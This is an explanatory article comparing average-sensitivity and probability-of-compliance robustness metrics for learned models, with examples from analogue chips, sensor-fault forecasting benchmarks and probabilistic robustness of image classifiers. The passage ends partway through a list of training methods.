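# Measuring the robustness of learned models to deployment variation: average sensitivity and rare failures

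## What varies in deployment and what is being measured

A learned model is a program, such as a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that training has fitted to data. Its robustness is how well it keeps working when the conditions of use differ from the conditions of testing. Developers usually test a model under a few conditions and then release it into many more. Deployment variation is any difference between testing and use, including differences in the inputs, the hardware or the wording of a request, and differences due to chance. Some robustness scores measure how much performance changes on average, while others measure how often it stays within a stated limit, and the two kinds of score can rank models differently.

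### One network on thousands of chips

Analogue chips are a good first example because each one runs a slightly different version of the same network. An ordinary computer moves every weight from memory to a processor before multiplying by it. Analogue in-memory computing saves time and energy by avoiding most of that traffic, as *RACE-AIMC* (2026) explains. The chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny memory device and receives the inputs as voltages. The output currents are the summed products of the weights and inputs. But the memory devices have random flaws, so each chip makes its own mistakes.

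In *Improving Realistic Worst-Case Performance of NVCiM DNN Accelerators*, Yan, Qin and colleagues (2023) studied the effect by simulating 10,000 copies of the chip. For each copy, they drew a random error for every memory device and recorded the resulting network's accuracy. They illustrate their scoring method with a network whose accuracy falls below 46.23% on 5% of the copies.

A high average can hide severe failures. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 9,500 copies classify 92% of images correctly and the other 500 only 40%. The mean is 89.4%, and a buyer who sees only that figure has no reason to suspect that one chip in twenty is close to useless. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, argues that average accuracy alone cannot establish the robustness of these chips, because rare combinations of device errors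 may cause massive accuracy losses.

### Notation

Let d be one variation, such as the full set of device errors on one chip, drawn from a distribution D. Performance under d is g(d), and nominal performance, with no variation, is g(0). The requirement t is the minimum acceptable performance. If t is 80% in the invented example, a chip complies when g(d) ≥ 80%, and the probability of compliance is 0.95.

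*Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2023) describes how to construct D for simulated chips. Engineers first measure real devices to learn how far a stored conductance deviates from its target. They calculate the target for every device in the network, draw an error for each, and record the network's accuracy. They repeat the draw and the accuracy measurement until the distribution of accuracies stabilizes. Each device commonly stores two bits, so a four-bit weight needs two devices, and an error in the device holding the upper bits changes the weight four times as much as the same error in the other.

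The recipe also simplifies by treating errors as independent from device to device, although fabrication flaws produce errors that correlate across a chip. A flaw that shifted thousands of weights in the same direction could do far more damage than independent errors, which partly cancel, and a D built on independent errors omits such flaws. Any score that uses D depends on choices like this.

The notation fits a more general account from the philosophy of science. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes robustness by a target (what should stay stable), a modifier (what changes), a domain (which changes count) and a tolerance (how much movement in the target is acceptable). Here g is the target, d is a change to the modifier, and t is g(0) minus the tolerated drop. Their definition contains no probabilities, so one bad chip inside the domain violates it, however rarely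 such a chip occurs. This matters in practice because the worst case can be extremely unlikely. In their 10,000-copy study, Yan and colleagues put the probability of the worst permitted combination of device errors below 10^-100.

### Where the variation comes from

*Inputs.* Freiesleben and Grote cite a model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that matched certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs, because the lighting was poor.

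*Weights and hardware.* Analogue chips are the obvious example, but ordinary digital chips vary too. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates from Google's data centres that about 1,000 chips per million silently corrupt data, meaning that the program finishes normally but its output is wrong. On machine-learning accelerators already known to be defective, the median rate was roughly one wrong output per 1,100 hours of checking (916,000 per billion hours).

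*Prompts and settings.* A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives to a language model. Two wordings of the same question may get different answers. Server settings also affect responses. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that some requests to the company's Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs, which degraded the responses. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour.

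*Chance within a run.* A language model usually picks each piece of its answer at random from a set of weighted options, so it can succeed on a prompt in one run and fail in the next even if nothing else has changed. In this case, d includes the random draw.

A deployed system is subject to all of these variations at once. A test that varies only the chip keeps the lighting, prompt and server settings at their nominal values, so its D is narrower than the one users face.

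### Two averages

The score s(x, d) is 1 if the model answers input x correctly under variation d, and 0 otherwise. Test accuracy under d, written g(d), is the mean of s(x, d) over the test inputs. The usual headline figure is the mean of g(d) over D, so averaging over either inputs or variations can hide a failure.

*Input Loss Curvature as a Predictor of Sample Vulnerability to Hardware-Noise* (Sharma, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loss at the input step. Sharma and colleagues simulated analogue chips and counted the images that a network classified correctly in digital form but wrongly on the chip, after sorting the images into ten equal groups by curvature, a measure of how sharply the network's error changes when the image changes slightly. For a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten categories, the failure rate was 0.14% in the lowest-curvature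 group and 3.4% in the highest. For a deeper network on the hundred-category version, the rates were 8.54% and 44.4%. High-curvature images tended to be blurred, partly hidden or taken from odd angles, so a network whose camera mostly captures such images would do much worse than the overall average suggests. The simulated weights were programmed only once per configuration, so the figures clearly show the gap between groups of inputs but not how that gap changes from chip to chip.

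If 1,000 chips in a million are faulty and get every answer wrong, mean accuracy across the fleet drops by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The failures may also be concentrated among a few users. Routing at Anthropic was "sticky", so after one of a user's requests had reached the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, while other users saw normal performance. The company's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

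Measurements on real analogue chips include variation both between chips and between runs on the same chip. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) reports ten runs on each of five chips. The error between the mean hardware result and the original software network was between 0.84% and 2.18%, depending on the chip. Yet only 90.3% of the test samples got the software network's classification every time. Nearly one sample in ten was classified differently from the software network at least once, a much larger share than one would expect from the chip averages.

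Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the two levels a formal shape for language models. With d standing for chance in the answer, the total variance of the score splits into two parts:

Var(s) = Var_x(E_d(s)) + E_x(Var_d(s))

The left-hand part is the variance between questions, some of which are harder than others. The right-hand part is the variance between repeated answers to the same question. Suppose one model always answers the same 50 of 100 questions correctly, and another has an even chance of answering each question correctly. Both average 50% and have a total variance of 0.25, but this variance is entirely between questions for the first model and entirely within questions for the second. A user could learn to avoid the questions the first model gets wrong, but this wouldn't work with the second model because it is equally likely to fail on every question.

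Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that randomness in the models' answers typically added more noise to the difference in scores than the choice of questions did. Wang recommends averaging over repeated answers to reduce this noise. That works well for deciding which model has the better mean, but it is the wrong method for finding rare failures because it hides the occasional bad answer.

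### Four classes of robustness metric

Engineers who design physical products have many robustness metrics. *Robustness Metrics* (Göhler, Eifler and Howard, 2016) reviewed 108 publications and found 38 conceptually different metrics, which it sorted by the information needed to compute them. A metric may require up to three pieces of information: how the output responds to a change, found from a model or an experiment (g in the notation above); what limits the output must meet (t); and how much the inputs really vary (D).

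| Class | Number of metrics | Response g | Requirement t | Distribution D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 16 | needed | not needed | not needed |
| Size of the feasible design space | 3 | needed | needed | not needed |
| Expectancy and dispersion | 16 | needed | not needed | needed |
| Probability of compliance | 3 | needed | needed | needed |

Sensitivity metrics relate a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. Feasible-space metrics measure how far the inputs can move before the output breaks a limit. Expectancy and dispersion metrics summarise the output under realistic variation, for instance by its mean or variance. Compliance metrics give the probability that the output stays within its limits.

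Göhler and colleagues compared the classes by applying a metric from each to a simplified accelerator pedal, modelled on the one behind Toyota's recall of several million cars in 2009 and 2010. In some cars the pedal had failed to return after the driver pressed it. A spring pushes the pedal back and a friction part damps the movement. The net return moment, a turning force, must stay above zero so that the throttle closes, and below 500 newton-millimetres so that the driver can hold the pedal down. The stress in the friction part must also stay below the strength of its material. The mechanism is realistic, but Göhler and colleagues made up the dimensions and limits, so the results don't apply to Toyota's actual pedals.

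One dimension of the mechanism is nominally 6 mm and has a sensitivity score of 2.6, so a 5% change in it changes the return moment by about 13%. In the feasible-space calculation, the nearest limit is 1.625 mm away and the whole permitted span is 4.175 mm. The expected manufacturing variation is only 0.035 mm, so the pedal looks very safe.

The measures that use D give a different result. When all the inputs vary, the return moment has a variance of 98,434, compared with 31.1 for the stress. Göhler and colleagues remark that such figures are hard to judge without the limits. The return moment's variance implies a standard deviation of about 314 newton-millimetres, while the permitted window is only 500 wide. The probability that the return moment falls within this window is 0.71, so nearly three pedals in ten would fail.

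The comfortable margin is consistent with the poor compliance because the margin was measured by varying one dimension with everything else fixed. Most of the non-compliance probably comes from the friction coefficient, which is 0.7 but may vary by 0.5 either way, and the spring stiffness, which may vary by a quarter. What D includes also affects the stress requirement, whose probability of compliance is 0.99 if the strength of the material is fixed and 0.94 if it varies. The paper reports a probability of 0.68 for meeting both requirements and takes this as a warning against treating requirements as independent. The example supports that warning only weakly, because independence would give almost the same result, 0.94 × 0.71 = 0.67.

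The scheme comes from product design. *Metric-driven Robust Design* (Göhler, 2017) developed it further for manufactured goods, which differ from unit to unit and in how they are used. Applying it to learned models extends it beyond its original purpose, and some parts are hard to adapt. The pedal has ten inputs and a formula, whereas a network may have millions of weights and no formula short enough to analyse by hand, so g mostly comes from experiment. The requirement is often less obvious than "the throttle must close", and someone has to choose it. Chip makers can estimate D by measuring devices, but nobody can take comparable measurements of prompts that people have yet to write.

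The scheme also leaves out metrics that only take the average, maximum or minimum of other metrics. Göhler and colleagues' omission matters more for networks than for pedals, because most scores for learned models are averages over test inputs. *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (2019) uses a typical one. For each input, it takes a probability of compliance, here the probability that random noise leaves the network's original answer unchanged, whether or not that answer is correct. It then averages these probabilities over the test set and, for Gaussian noise, over several noise strengths. Even at a single strength, a score of 0.99 could come from a network that changes its answer 1% of the time on every input, or from one that never changes its answer on 99% of inputs and always changes it on the rest.

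## Average sensitivity scores

Average sensitivity is the mean change in a model's output or performance over a set of variations. The estimation method that needs the least computation is to start from the nominal condition, change one factor slightly and record how much the output changes. Methods that need more computation repeat this from many starting points, or divide the total spread of the output among the factors that caused it. Most tests of learned models are simpler and average the error over a list of standard faults.

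### Derivatives and the first-order rule

The variation d is a list of p factors, d₁ to dₚ, such as the errors in p memory devices on a chip. The local derivative ∂g/∂dᵢ is the change in performance per unit change in factor i while the other factors stay at their nominal values. An experimenter can estimate every derivative with p + 1 runs, one at the nominal condition and one for each factor. For a neural network, the backpropagation algorithm used in training computes all of them in about the time of a few runs. Accuracy has no useful derivative because it is only a count of right and wrong answers, so developers usually differentiate the loss, a smooth measure of the network's error. Reworded prompts have no derivative either, since nothing lies halfway between two wordings, so testers average over a list of wordings instead.

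A large derivative matters little if the factor hardly varies. The first-order rule therefore combines the derivative with the factor's variance:

Var(g) ≈ Σᵢ (∂g/∂dᵢ)² Var(dᵢ)

The rule replaces g with a straight-line approximation around the nominal condition, then adds the variances of the separate terms (Piano, 2026, *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty*). Each term is one factor's contribution. *Influence of passenger head-position uncertainty on infection risk predictions* (2026) defines an input's sensitivity as the fraction of the output variance it causes. Suppose three independent factors contribute standard deviations of 3, 2 and 1 percentage points to a chip's accuracy. The total standard deviation is √14, or about 3.7 points. Removing the largest source would reduce it to 2.2 points, while removing the smallest would reduce it only to 3.6.

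The short form of the rule holds only for uncorrelated factors. For correlated factors, Piano adds a covariance term for every pair, and these terms can make up most of the total variance. If 10,000 device errors each shift an output by a standard deviation of 0.001, the output's standard deviation is 0.1 when the errors are independent and 10 when they all move together, even though the derivatives and individual variances are the same.

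The straight-line approximation is the other weak point. For highly nonlinear functions, it is satisfactory only when the inputs vary very little, according to *An analytic method for sensitivity analysis of complex systems* (2016). Adding curvature terms helps, but the estimates still depend on the size of the trial step if the output changes irregularly, according to the passenger study.

### Two errors that do harm only together

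The rule can fail badly. Suppose a chip has two device errors, d₁ and d₂, each with a nominal value of 0 and equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. The chip classifies 92% of images correctly when d₁ + d₂ is at most 1, and 40% when the sum is larger.

Small errors around the nominal condition don't change the accuracy, so both derivatives are zero and the first-order rule gives a variance of zero. But the possible pairs of errors fill a square of area 4, and the failing pairs fill a triangle of area 0.5 in one corner, so one chip in eight fails. The true mean accuracy is 85.5%, and the standard deviation is 52 × √(1/8 × 7/8), or 17.2 points.

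An experimenter who changes one factor at a time from the nominal condition would miss the failure even with larger steps. With d₂ at 0, d₁ can rise to 1 without a failure, and with d₁ at 0, so can d₂. The derivative is also zero almost everywhere else in the square, so averaging it over many random points still gives zero. Finding the failure requires a finite step in one error from a point where the other is already large.

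### The Morris method

The Morris method takes such steps. It is a global method, meaning that it covers the whole permitted range of the factors, whereas a derivative describes a single point. The experimenter picks a random starting point and changes one factor by a fixed step Δ. The resulting change in output, divided by Δ, is that factor's elementary effect:

Eᵢ(d) = [g(d₁, …, dᵢ + Δ, …, dₚ) − g(d)] / Δ

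The experimenter then leaves that factor at its new value, changes the next one, and continues until every factor has changed once. Repeating this from r starting points takes r(p + 1) runs, which *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes as manageable even for models with many parameters. In the chip example, a step of 1 in d₁ from the point (−0.2, 0.8) lowers accuracy by 52 points, while the same step from (−0.9, −0.5) does not lower it.

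The usual summary of a factor's elementary effects is their mean and standard deviation. The mean can mislead because increases and decreases cancel, as *A Mathematical Model of Hematopoiesis during Systemic Infection* (2025) points out. For example, if g = d₁ × d₂, with both factors again uniform between −1 and 1, the elementary effect of d₁ is d₂. Its positive and negative values cancel, so the mean effect is 0 even though d₁ affects g. The mean absolute effect is 0.5. *Mathematical modeling and sensitivity analysis of hypoxia-activated drugs* (2025) uses the mean absolute effect because it is a more reliable guide to a factor's overall importance.

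The standard deviation of the effects in the product example is 0.58. A large value like this means that the factor's effect changes from place to place. This may be because the factor interacts with others or because its own effect is curved, and the method doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices do separate the two. They divide the variance of the output into shares for each factor alone, for each pair, and so on. The first-order index of factor i is

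Sᵢ = Var(E[g | dᵢ]) / Var(g)

The first-order index of a factor dᵢ measures how much the average of g over all the other factors varies as dᵢ changes. The total index also includes every interaction involving dᵢ. It equals the share of the variance in g that would remain, on average, if all the other factors were known.

In the threshold example, a chip with a positive d₁ fails with probability d₁/2, and one with a negative d₁ never fails. The variance of this probability is 5/192, and the variance of failure is 21/192, so S₁ is 5/21, or 0.24. S₂ is the same by symmetry. The interaction between d₁ and d₂ accounts for the other 0.52 of the variance, which makes each total index 0.76. For the product d₁ × d₂, both first-order indices are 0 and both total indices are 1. Reporting only first-order indices can therefore lead to the same mistake as using the derivative.

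Computing average sensitivity scores takes a large number of model runs. In *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) applied several methods to a ten-input model of how strongly a material resists deformation.

| Method | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Morris | 44 | Input 6 matters most and interacts with others; 3 and 7 also matter |
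| Squared derivative, averaged over many points | 200 | Inputs 4 and 8 have no effect; upper bound of 1.6 on the total index of input 6 |
| Sobol, through an emulator | 1,000 | Input 6 alone causes about 70% of the variance, input 3 about 10%, input 7 about 5%, and inputs 3 and 6 jointly 6% |
| Sobol, directly from the model | 2,000,000 | Main and total indices match those from the emulator |

An emulator is a statistical model that is fitted to a limited number of real runs and takes little compute to run. Without an emulator, the direct method was unreliable at 1,000 runs. The 44 Morris runs were enough to find the important inputs, but not to show how much of the variance each one caused. The bound of 1.6 is of little use because no input can cause more than 100% of the variance.

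Sobol indices also rely on variance as the measure of spread. When Francom and Nachtsheim used an index based on how far the whole output distribution shifts when one input is fixed, input 7 overtook input 3 as the second most important. Variance combines many small deviations and a few large ones into one number, so a factor that accounts for little of the variance could still cause the worst results.

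Sensitivity analysis takes even more computation for learned models because they have so many inputs. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, used 65,536 sample points to compute Sobol indices for a tiny network that predicts diabetes from eight patient measurements. Glucose, body mass index and age had the highest indices. Retrained on those three and insulin, the network had a test accuracy of about 80%, close to the original 82.5%, while the four discarded measurements gave only 69%. But they call the method practically impossible for the larger networks that classify images, where every pixel is an input. One way around this is to treat a few kinds of image alteration as the factors instead of the pixels. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) applies Sobol indices to an image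 network under several simultaneous alterations.

### Averages over a list of faults

Most robustness benchmarks for learned models skip the division into factors. They apply a fixed list of faults at several severities and average the results. The model for this approach is ImageNet-C, an image benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2018, with 15 types of corruption at five severities each. Let E(c, s) be a model's error under corruption c at severity s, and E(0) its nominal error. Three scores are common:

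- Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the mean of E(c, s) over all corruptions and severities. The name says performance, but for tasks that predict a number the score is usually an error, so lower is better.
- Relative performance under corruption (rPC) is mPC divided by E(0). A value of 1 means no degradation on average.
- Mean corruption error (mCE) divides the model's error on each corruption, summed over severities, by that of a fixed reference model. It then averages these ratios over the corruptions. ImageNet-C used AlexNet, an older image network, as the reference.

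Dividing by the reference model's error stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the mCE. If a model has 40% error on blurred images where the reference has 80%, and both have 20% on noisy ones, the ratios are 0.5 and 1, and the mCE is 0.75. But the result depends on the reference, so a corruption that the reference handles unusually well will look like a weakness of the new model.

All three require a choice of D, the distribution of variations, even if nobody states one. Averaging equally over a list of faults amounts to assuming that they are all equally common.

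### Forecasting with faulty sensors

Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, tested what difference it makes to average over faults. Their benchmark has four datasets: air pollution in Beijing, wind turbine power, electricity transformer readings, and traffic on Californian freeways. They applied eight kinds of fault, including noise, drift, stuck sensors and missing data, to the past readings that a model receives, and left the future values to be predicted unchanged. For each fault, they drew the severity at random between zero and a fixed maximum. They measured degradation as the squared error with the fault divided by the squared error without it. The mean over the eight faults is the same measure as rPC, though the paper uses a different name, and the maximum is the worst-scenario degradation.

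They compared seven forecasters. Five were trained on each dataset, one (SeasonalNaive) simply repeats past values, and one (Chronos-2) is a large pretrained model used as it came. Mean and worst-scenario degradation picked the same leader on three of the four datasets. The exception was traffic:

| Forecaster | Nominal error | Mean error with faults | Worst-scenario error | Mean degradation | Worst-scenario degradation |
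|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.726 | 0.778 | 0.932 | 1.071 | 1.284 |
| DLinear | 0.684 | 0.740 | 0.806 | 1.081 | 1.177 |
| SeasonalNaive | 1.270 | 1.381 | 1.537 | 1.087 | 1.210 |
| ModernTCN | 0.575 | 0.639 | 0.728 | 1.111 | 1.265 |
| TSMixer | 0.631 | 0.702 | 0.814 | 1.113 | 1.290 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.602 | 0.778 | 1.150 | 1.293 | 1.911 |
| PatchTST | 0.453 | 0.587 | 0.759 | 1.296 | 1.676 |

GRU ranks first by mean degradation but fourth by worst scenario. This difference is sensitive to the random seed, because in one of two repeats with a different seed GRU's worst-scenario degradation was 1.187, which would have ranked it second. The bottom two models are a clearer example, since Chronos-2 and PatchTST have almost the same mean degradation, but the worst fault nearly doubles Chronos-2's error and raises PatchTST's by about two thirds.

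Dividing by nominal error changes the ranking more than switching from the mean to the maximum does. PatchTST has the lowest mean error with faults but ranks last by mean degradation, because its nominal error is so low that any increase looks large by comparison. An operator who cares about the absolute size of the errors would choose it over GRU.

A more worrying result comes from PatchTST on the Beijing data. Windmann and colleagues trained it with three random seeds, each time choosing the settings that did best on undamaged data. The nominal errors were 0.338, 0.333 and 0.330, but the worst-scenario degradations were 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. The second model was extremely sensitive to brief spikes in the readings, which could not be seen from its nominal error. A mean over all eight faults would have shown much less of this sensitivity. If the other seven had done no harm, the mean degradation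 would have been 1.31.

A change can also improve the average while making the worst case worse. RevIN rescales each sensor's readings by their recent mean and spread. On the traffic data, it reduced the mean error with faults by 0.011, averaged over four forecasters, but increased the worst-scenario error by 0.071. This may be because a stuck or drifting sensor distorts the mean and spread that RevIN uses.

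Even for the worst-scenario score, Windmann and colleagues average over severities before taking the maximum over faults. A model that performs well under mild drift but very poorly under severe drift can therefore get the same score as one that degrades steadily.

### Virtual sensing and the type of fault

A virtual sensor estimates a quantity that is hard to measure, such as the temperature of a tyre on a moving car, from sensors that are easier to install. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) tested six types of model on nine datasets. They also tested three versions of one of the models, a transformer called TST, that were trained to be more robust. They applied ten kinds of fault to one sensor at a time, at 20 severities. Besides mPC and rPC, they recorded the lowest severity at which any fault on any sensor made the model no better than always predicting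 the average of the training data.

ModernTCN had the lowest nominal error overall but the worst rPC, with errors 2.11 times the nominal level on average. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had an rPC of 1.28 without special training. TST scored 1.72, and adversarial training, which adds deliberately harmful inputs to the training data, reduced this to 1.25. All three robust versions of TST had higher nominal errors than the original. But rPC again exaggerates the weakness of an accurate model. When estimating heart rate from a wrist device, ModernTCN had the worst rPC of all nine models, 2.19, but still had the lowest mean error under faults, at 5.3 beats per minute compared with 9.7 for the next-best model.

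The tyre-temperature data give the clearest example of a good average with a bad exception. XGBoost had the lowest mean error under faults of all the models, about half the error of always predicting the average. Yet at the lowest severity tested, at least one fault on one sensor made it no better than predicting the average. The mean covers 2,200 combinations of fault, sensor and severity, so one bad combination barely changes it. However, even the lowest severity can be a serious fault. A stuck sensor at that setting reports a constant value close to its average, so its readings carry no information. The test set was also small, with 280 samples.

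Rankings also changed with the type of fault. Stuck sensors were the hardest for most models, with errors 1.92 times the nominal level on average, and a soft form of clipping was the easiest, at 1.07. The version of TST trained with randomly missing sensors was the best of the nine models when a sensor clipped its readings and the worst when it produced occasional outliers. A third version of TST, pretrained to reconstruct damaged signals, was best on constant offsets, drift and stuck sensors, and XGBoost was best on outliers and noise. Brandt and colleagues report the scores for each fault separately because an average over all ten faults is a poor guide for a plant whose sensors mostly fail in one way.

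Differences between the models were statistically significant for mPC and rPC (p < 0.001) but not for the worst-case measure, the severity at which a model first became useless (p = 0.19). This measure is a minimum over thousands of combinations, so it depends on a single one of them. The best model by this measure also varied greatly from dataset to dataset.

Both benchmarks test one fault at a time, and Brandt and colleagues also limit each fault to one sensor. A failure that occurs only when two faults coincide, like the one in the two-error chip, would not appear in either the mean or the maximum.

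### When the maximum fails too

Some averages score the stability of an explanation instead of a prediction. An explanation here is a map of how much each part of the input, such as each pixel, contributed to the model's answer. Two such scores, AVG-Sensitivity and MAX-Sensitivity, start from an input x and draw random inputs x′ within a small distance ε of it. With f(x) as the explanation for x, they are the average and the maximum of

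‖f(x′) − f(x)‖

over the sampled inputs, where the bars denote the overall size of the difference. A score of 0 means that the explanation never changes.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures*, tested AVG-Sensitivity and MAX-Sensitivity on two cases where they knew what the scores should be. The first was a decision tree, whose explanations they could read directly from its structure. Both scores were 0.000, as expected. In the second, they replaced the explanations with random noise and the predictions with random numbers, so that nothing was stable, and expected a score of 1. AVG-Sensitivity was 0.010 and MAX-Sensitivity was 0.011.

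Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the near-zero results to how the scores define "nearby" inputs, which they say excludes the samples that would reveal the instability. But by the formula above, two independent noise maps of only 10 by 10 pixels would typically differ by about 14, and the score is not capped at 1. The results therefore probably come from how the software selected or scaled the samples, and may not apply to every implementation. Under either explanation, taking the maximum did not make the score detect the instability, because a maximum misses harmful variations that were never in the set, just as an average does.

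### What average scores do well

Estimating an average score takes few tests. In the earlier example of 10,000 invented chips, accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.3 points, so testing 100 chips would estimate the mean with a standard error of about 1.1 points. That is precise enough to compare two designs that differ by five points. Finding the factors that matter can also take few tests, as with the 44 Morris runs on the ten-input model.

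Engineers can also use average sensitivity scores to decide what to repair. If one memory device or sensor causes most of the variance, replacing it with a better part will help more than small improvements everywhere. A single pass rate doesn't show which factor caused the failures.

Finally, average scores can be calculated without setting a performance requirement. Windmann and colleagues could compare forecasters on air pollution and freeway traffic without anyone deciding how large an error a city or road operator can accept. The lack of a requirement also limits the conclusions that the scores can support. The benchmark does not estimate how often each fault occurs in use, and Windmann and colleagues warn that its scores can neither certify a system as safe nor set its operating limits.

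## Probability of meeting a requirement

A requirement turns a measurement of performance into a pass or a fail. The probability of compliance is the probability of a pass:

P(g(d) ≥ t)

As before, g(d) is the model's performance under variation d, t is the minimum acceptable performance, and D is the distribution from which d is drawn. An engineer can estimate the probability that g(d) ≥ t by drawing many variations from D, measuring performance under each, and calculating the share that reach t. Excellent performance under some variations can't make up for failures under others, as it can in a mean, because every pass counts the same no matter how far performance exceeds t.

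### From factory yield to neural networks

Manufacturers call this quantity yield, the share of units from a production line that meet the specification. The hypothetical batch of 10,000 chips has a yield of 95% when the requirement is 80% accuracy. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 24029-1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), covers ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. It gives the number of defective units as an example of a quantity that statistical methods can check against a target.

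Yield applies directly to analogue chips, which differ from one another as other manufactured goods do. Copies of an ordinary software network are identical, so researchers moved the variation to the inputs. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a definition that they called probabilistic robustness. It considers pairs of inputs, x and x′, drawn from the distribution of real inputs and no further apart than a distance γ. The network f is robust if

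P(‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ) ≥ 1 − ρ

For all but a small fraction ρ of pairs of inputs, the outputs may differ by at most k times the difference between the inputs. Earlier definitions required the same output for every nearby input. Mangal and colleagues considered this too strict when nobody is attacking the network, because a failure on a highly unlikely input may be acceptable in practice.

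### One input, then many

Most later work starts from a single input. Let x be an image with the correct label y, and let d be random noise that changes no pixel by more than γ. The probabilistic robustness of the network at x is

PR(x) = P(f(x + d) = y)

The probability of compliance here is the probability that the network answers correctly when noise is added. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, instead requires the answer to stay the same as without noise, so a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer for an image counts as robust there. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, avoid this by scoring only the images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

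There are two common ways to turn these probabilities into one score for the network. The simplest is to take the mean of PR(x) over the test images. The two-level score, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2022, sets a tolerance ρ for each image and then counts the images that meet it:

share of images with PR(x) ≥ 1 − ρ

The two scores can rank networks differently. Suppose network A misclassifies 2% of the noisy copies of every image, while network B misclassifies all the noisy copies of 3% of the images and none of the others.

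| Network | Mean PR | Two-level score, ρ = 1% | Two-level score, ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| B | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Network A does better than network B on the mean and at the looser tolerance, but worse at the stricter one. If the noise is new each time, taking several photographs and accepting the majority answer can help with network A, but not with network B, which gets the same three images wrong every time.

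The mean limits how poor the two-level score can be. By Markov's inequality, if the average failure probability is m, at most a fraction m/ρ of the images can have a failure probability above ρ. For a mean PR of 98%, m is 2%, so at most 20% of the images can fail more than a tenth of the time. But at a tolerance of 1%, the limit is 200%, which excludes nothing. A good mean therefore limits how many images can fail often, but not how many can fail slightly more often than a strict tolerance allows.

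### Adversarial robustness

A network is adversarially robust at x if no permitted change to x, however unlikely, makes its answer wrong. A single harmful pattern of pixel changes violates this, even if random noise would never produce that pattern in the product's lifetime. A network can therefore have a PR(x) of practically 100% without being adversarially robust at x. But if it is adversarially robust at x, its PR(x) is exactly 100% for any distribution over the permitted changes.

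Zhao links adversarial robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to reliability. In a benign environment, a sensor's noise doesn't depend on how it affects the network, and the sensor's owner may only need the risk of failure to stay below an acceptable level. An attacker finds and uses a noise pattern that makes the network fail, so the pattern's rarity under random noise gives no protection.

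Adversarial robustness is also much harder to measure. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, can have more than 10^200 neighbours (Mu and Lim, 2025, *Get Global Guarantees*), so nobody can test them all. Testers usually run an attack, which is an optimiser that searches for a harmful change, and report the share of images on which the attack fails. This share is an upper limit on the true robustness, because a better attack might succeed where the first one failed. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the same network had an accuracy of 33.45% under one attack and 0% under another.

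### The same curve read the other way

The probability of compliance is the share of variations under which a model meets the required performance level, t. It is 100% when t is zero and falls as t rises. To find percentile performance, an engineer instead chooses a share of variations, k%, and finds the performance level that only this share falls below. Yan and colleagues' illustrative network has an accuracy below 46.23% on 5% of the simulated chips, so its 5th-percentile performance is 46.23%. Equivalently, its probability of compliance is 95% for a requirement of 46.23%.

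Percentile performance makes a requirement unnecessary, and chip designers can train networks to raise it, but someone still has to choose k, and the choice can matter a great deal. In the invented batch where 9,500 chips classify 92% of images correctly and 500 classify 40%, the 4th percentile is 40% and the 6th is 92%, so an engineer who reports only the 6th would miss the bad chips. The probability of compliance is 95% for any requirement above 40% and up to 92%, so it shows that one chip in twenty fails but not how badly. Publishing the whole curve would show both how many chips fail and how badly.

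*Robustness Margin* (Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of the same name that combines a worst case within each image with a percentile across images. For each image that the network classifies correctly, the paper uses a verifier, a program that can prove statements about a network, to estimate the largest size of change that the network is certain to withstand. The robustness margin is the size that the network withstands on all but a chosen fraction σ of these images. In the paper's illustration, the margin is 0.44 for σ = 5%, and the network withstands every change up to a size of 2 on only 8% of the images.

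Kielhöfer and colleagues calculated the margin for three networks trained on MNIST. They chose one because it had withstood the largest changes on average in an earlier study, and another because its weakest image had withstood more than any other network's weakest image. At σ = 5% these two had equal margins, and both did better than the third, a more typical network. The higher average gave no advantage on the more fragile images. They note that the ranking could change with σ. Three small networks are also too few to show how often averages and margins disagree. Telling two of these networks apart took about 200 images, or 100 if the sizes of the changes that images withstand follow a log-normal distribution.

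### How training methods rank in PRBench

PRBench is the first benchmark of training methods for probabilistic robustness. It covers 229 models with ten network designs, trained on seven image datasets. Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods, which belong to four groups:

- Standard training uses the original images.
- Risk-based training adds random noise. The simplest version, corruption training, adds one random noise pattern to each image. Another version draws several patterns and minimises the expected shortfall, the mean loss over the worst of them.
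- Adversarial training runs an attack on each training image and teaches the network the correct answer for the altered image, or penalises it for changing its output. PGD is the usual attack.
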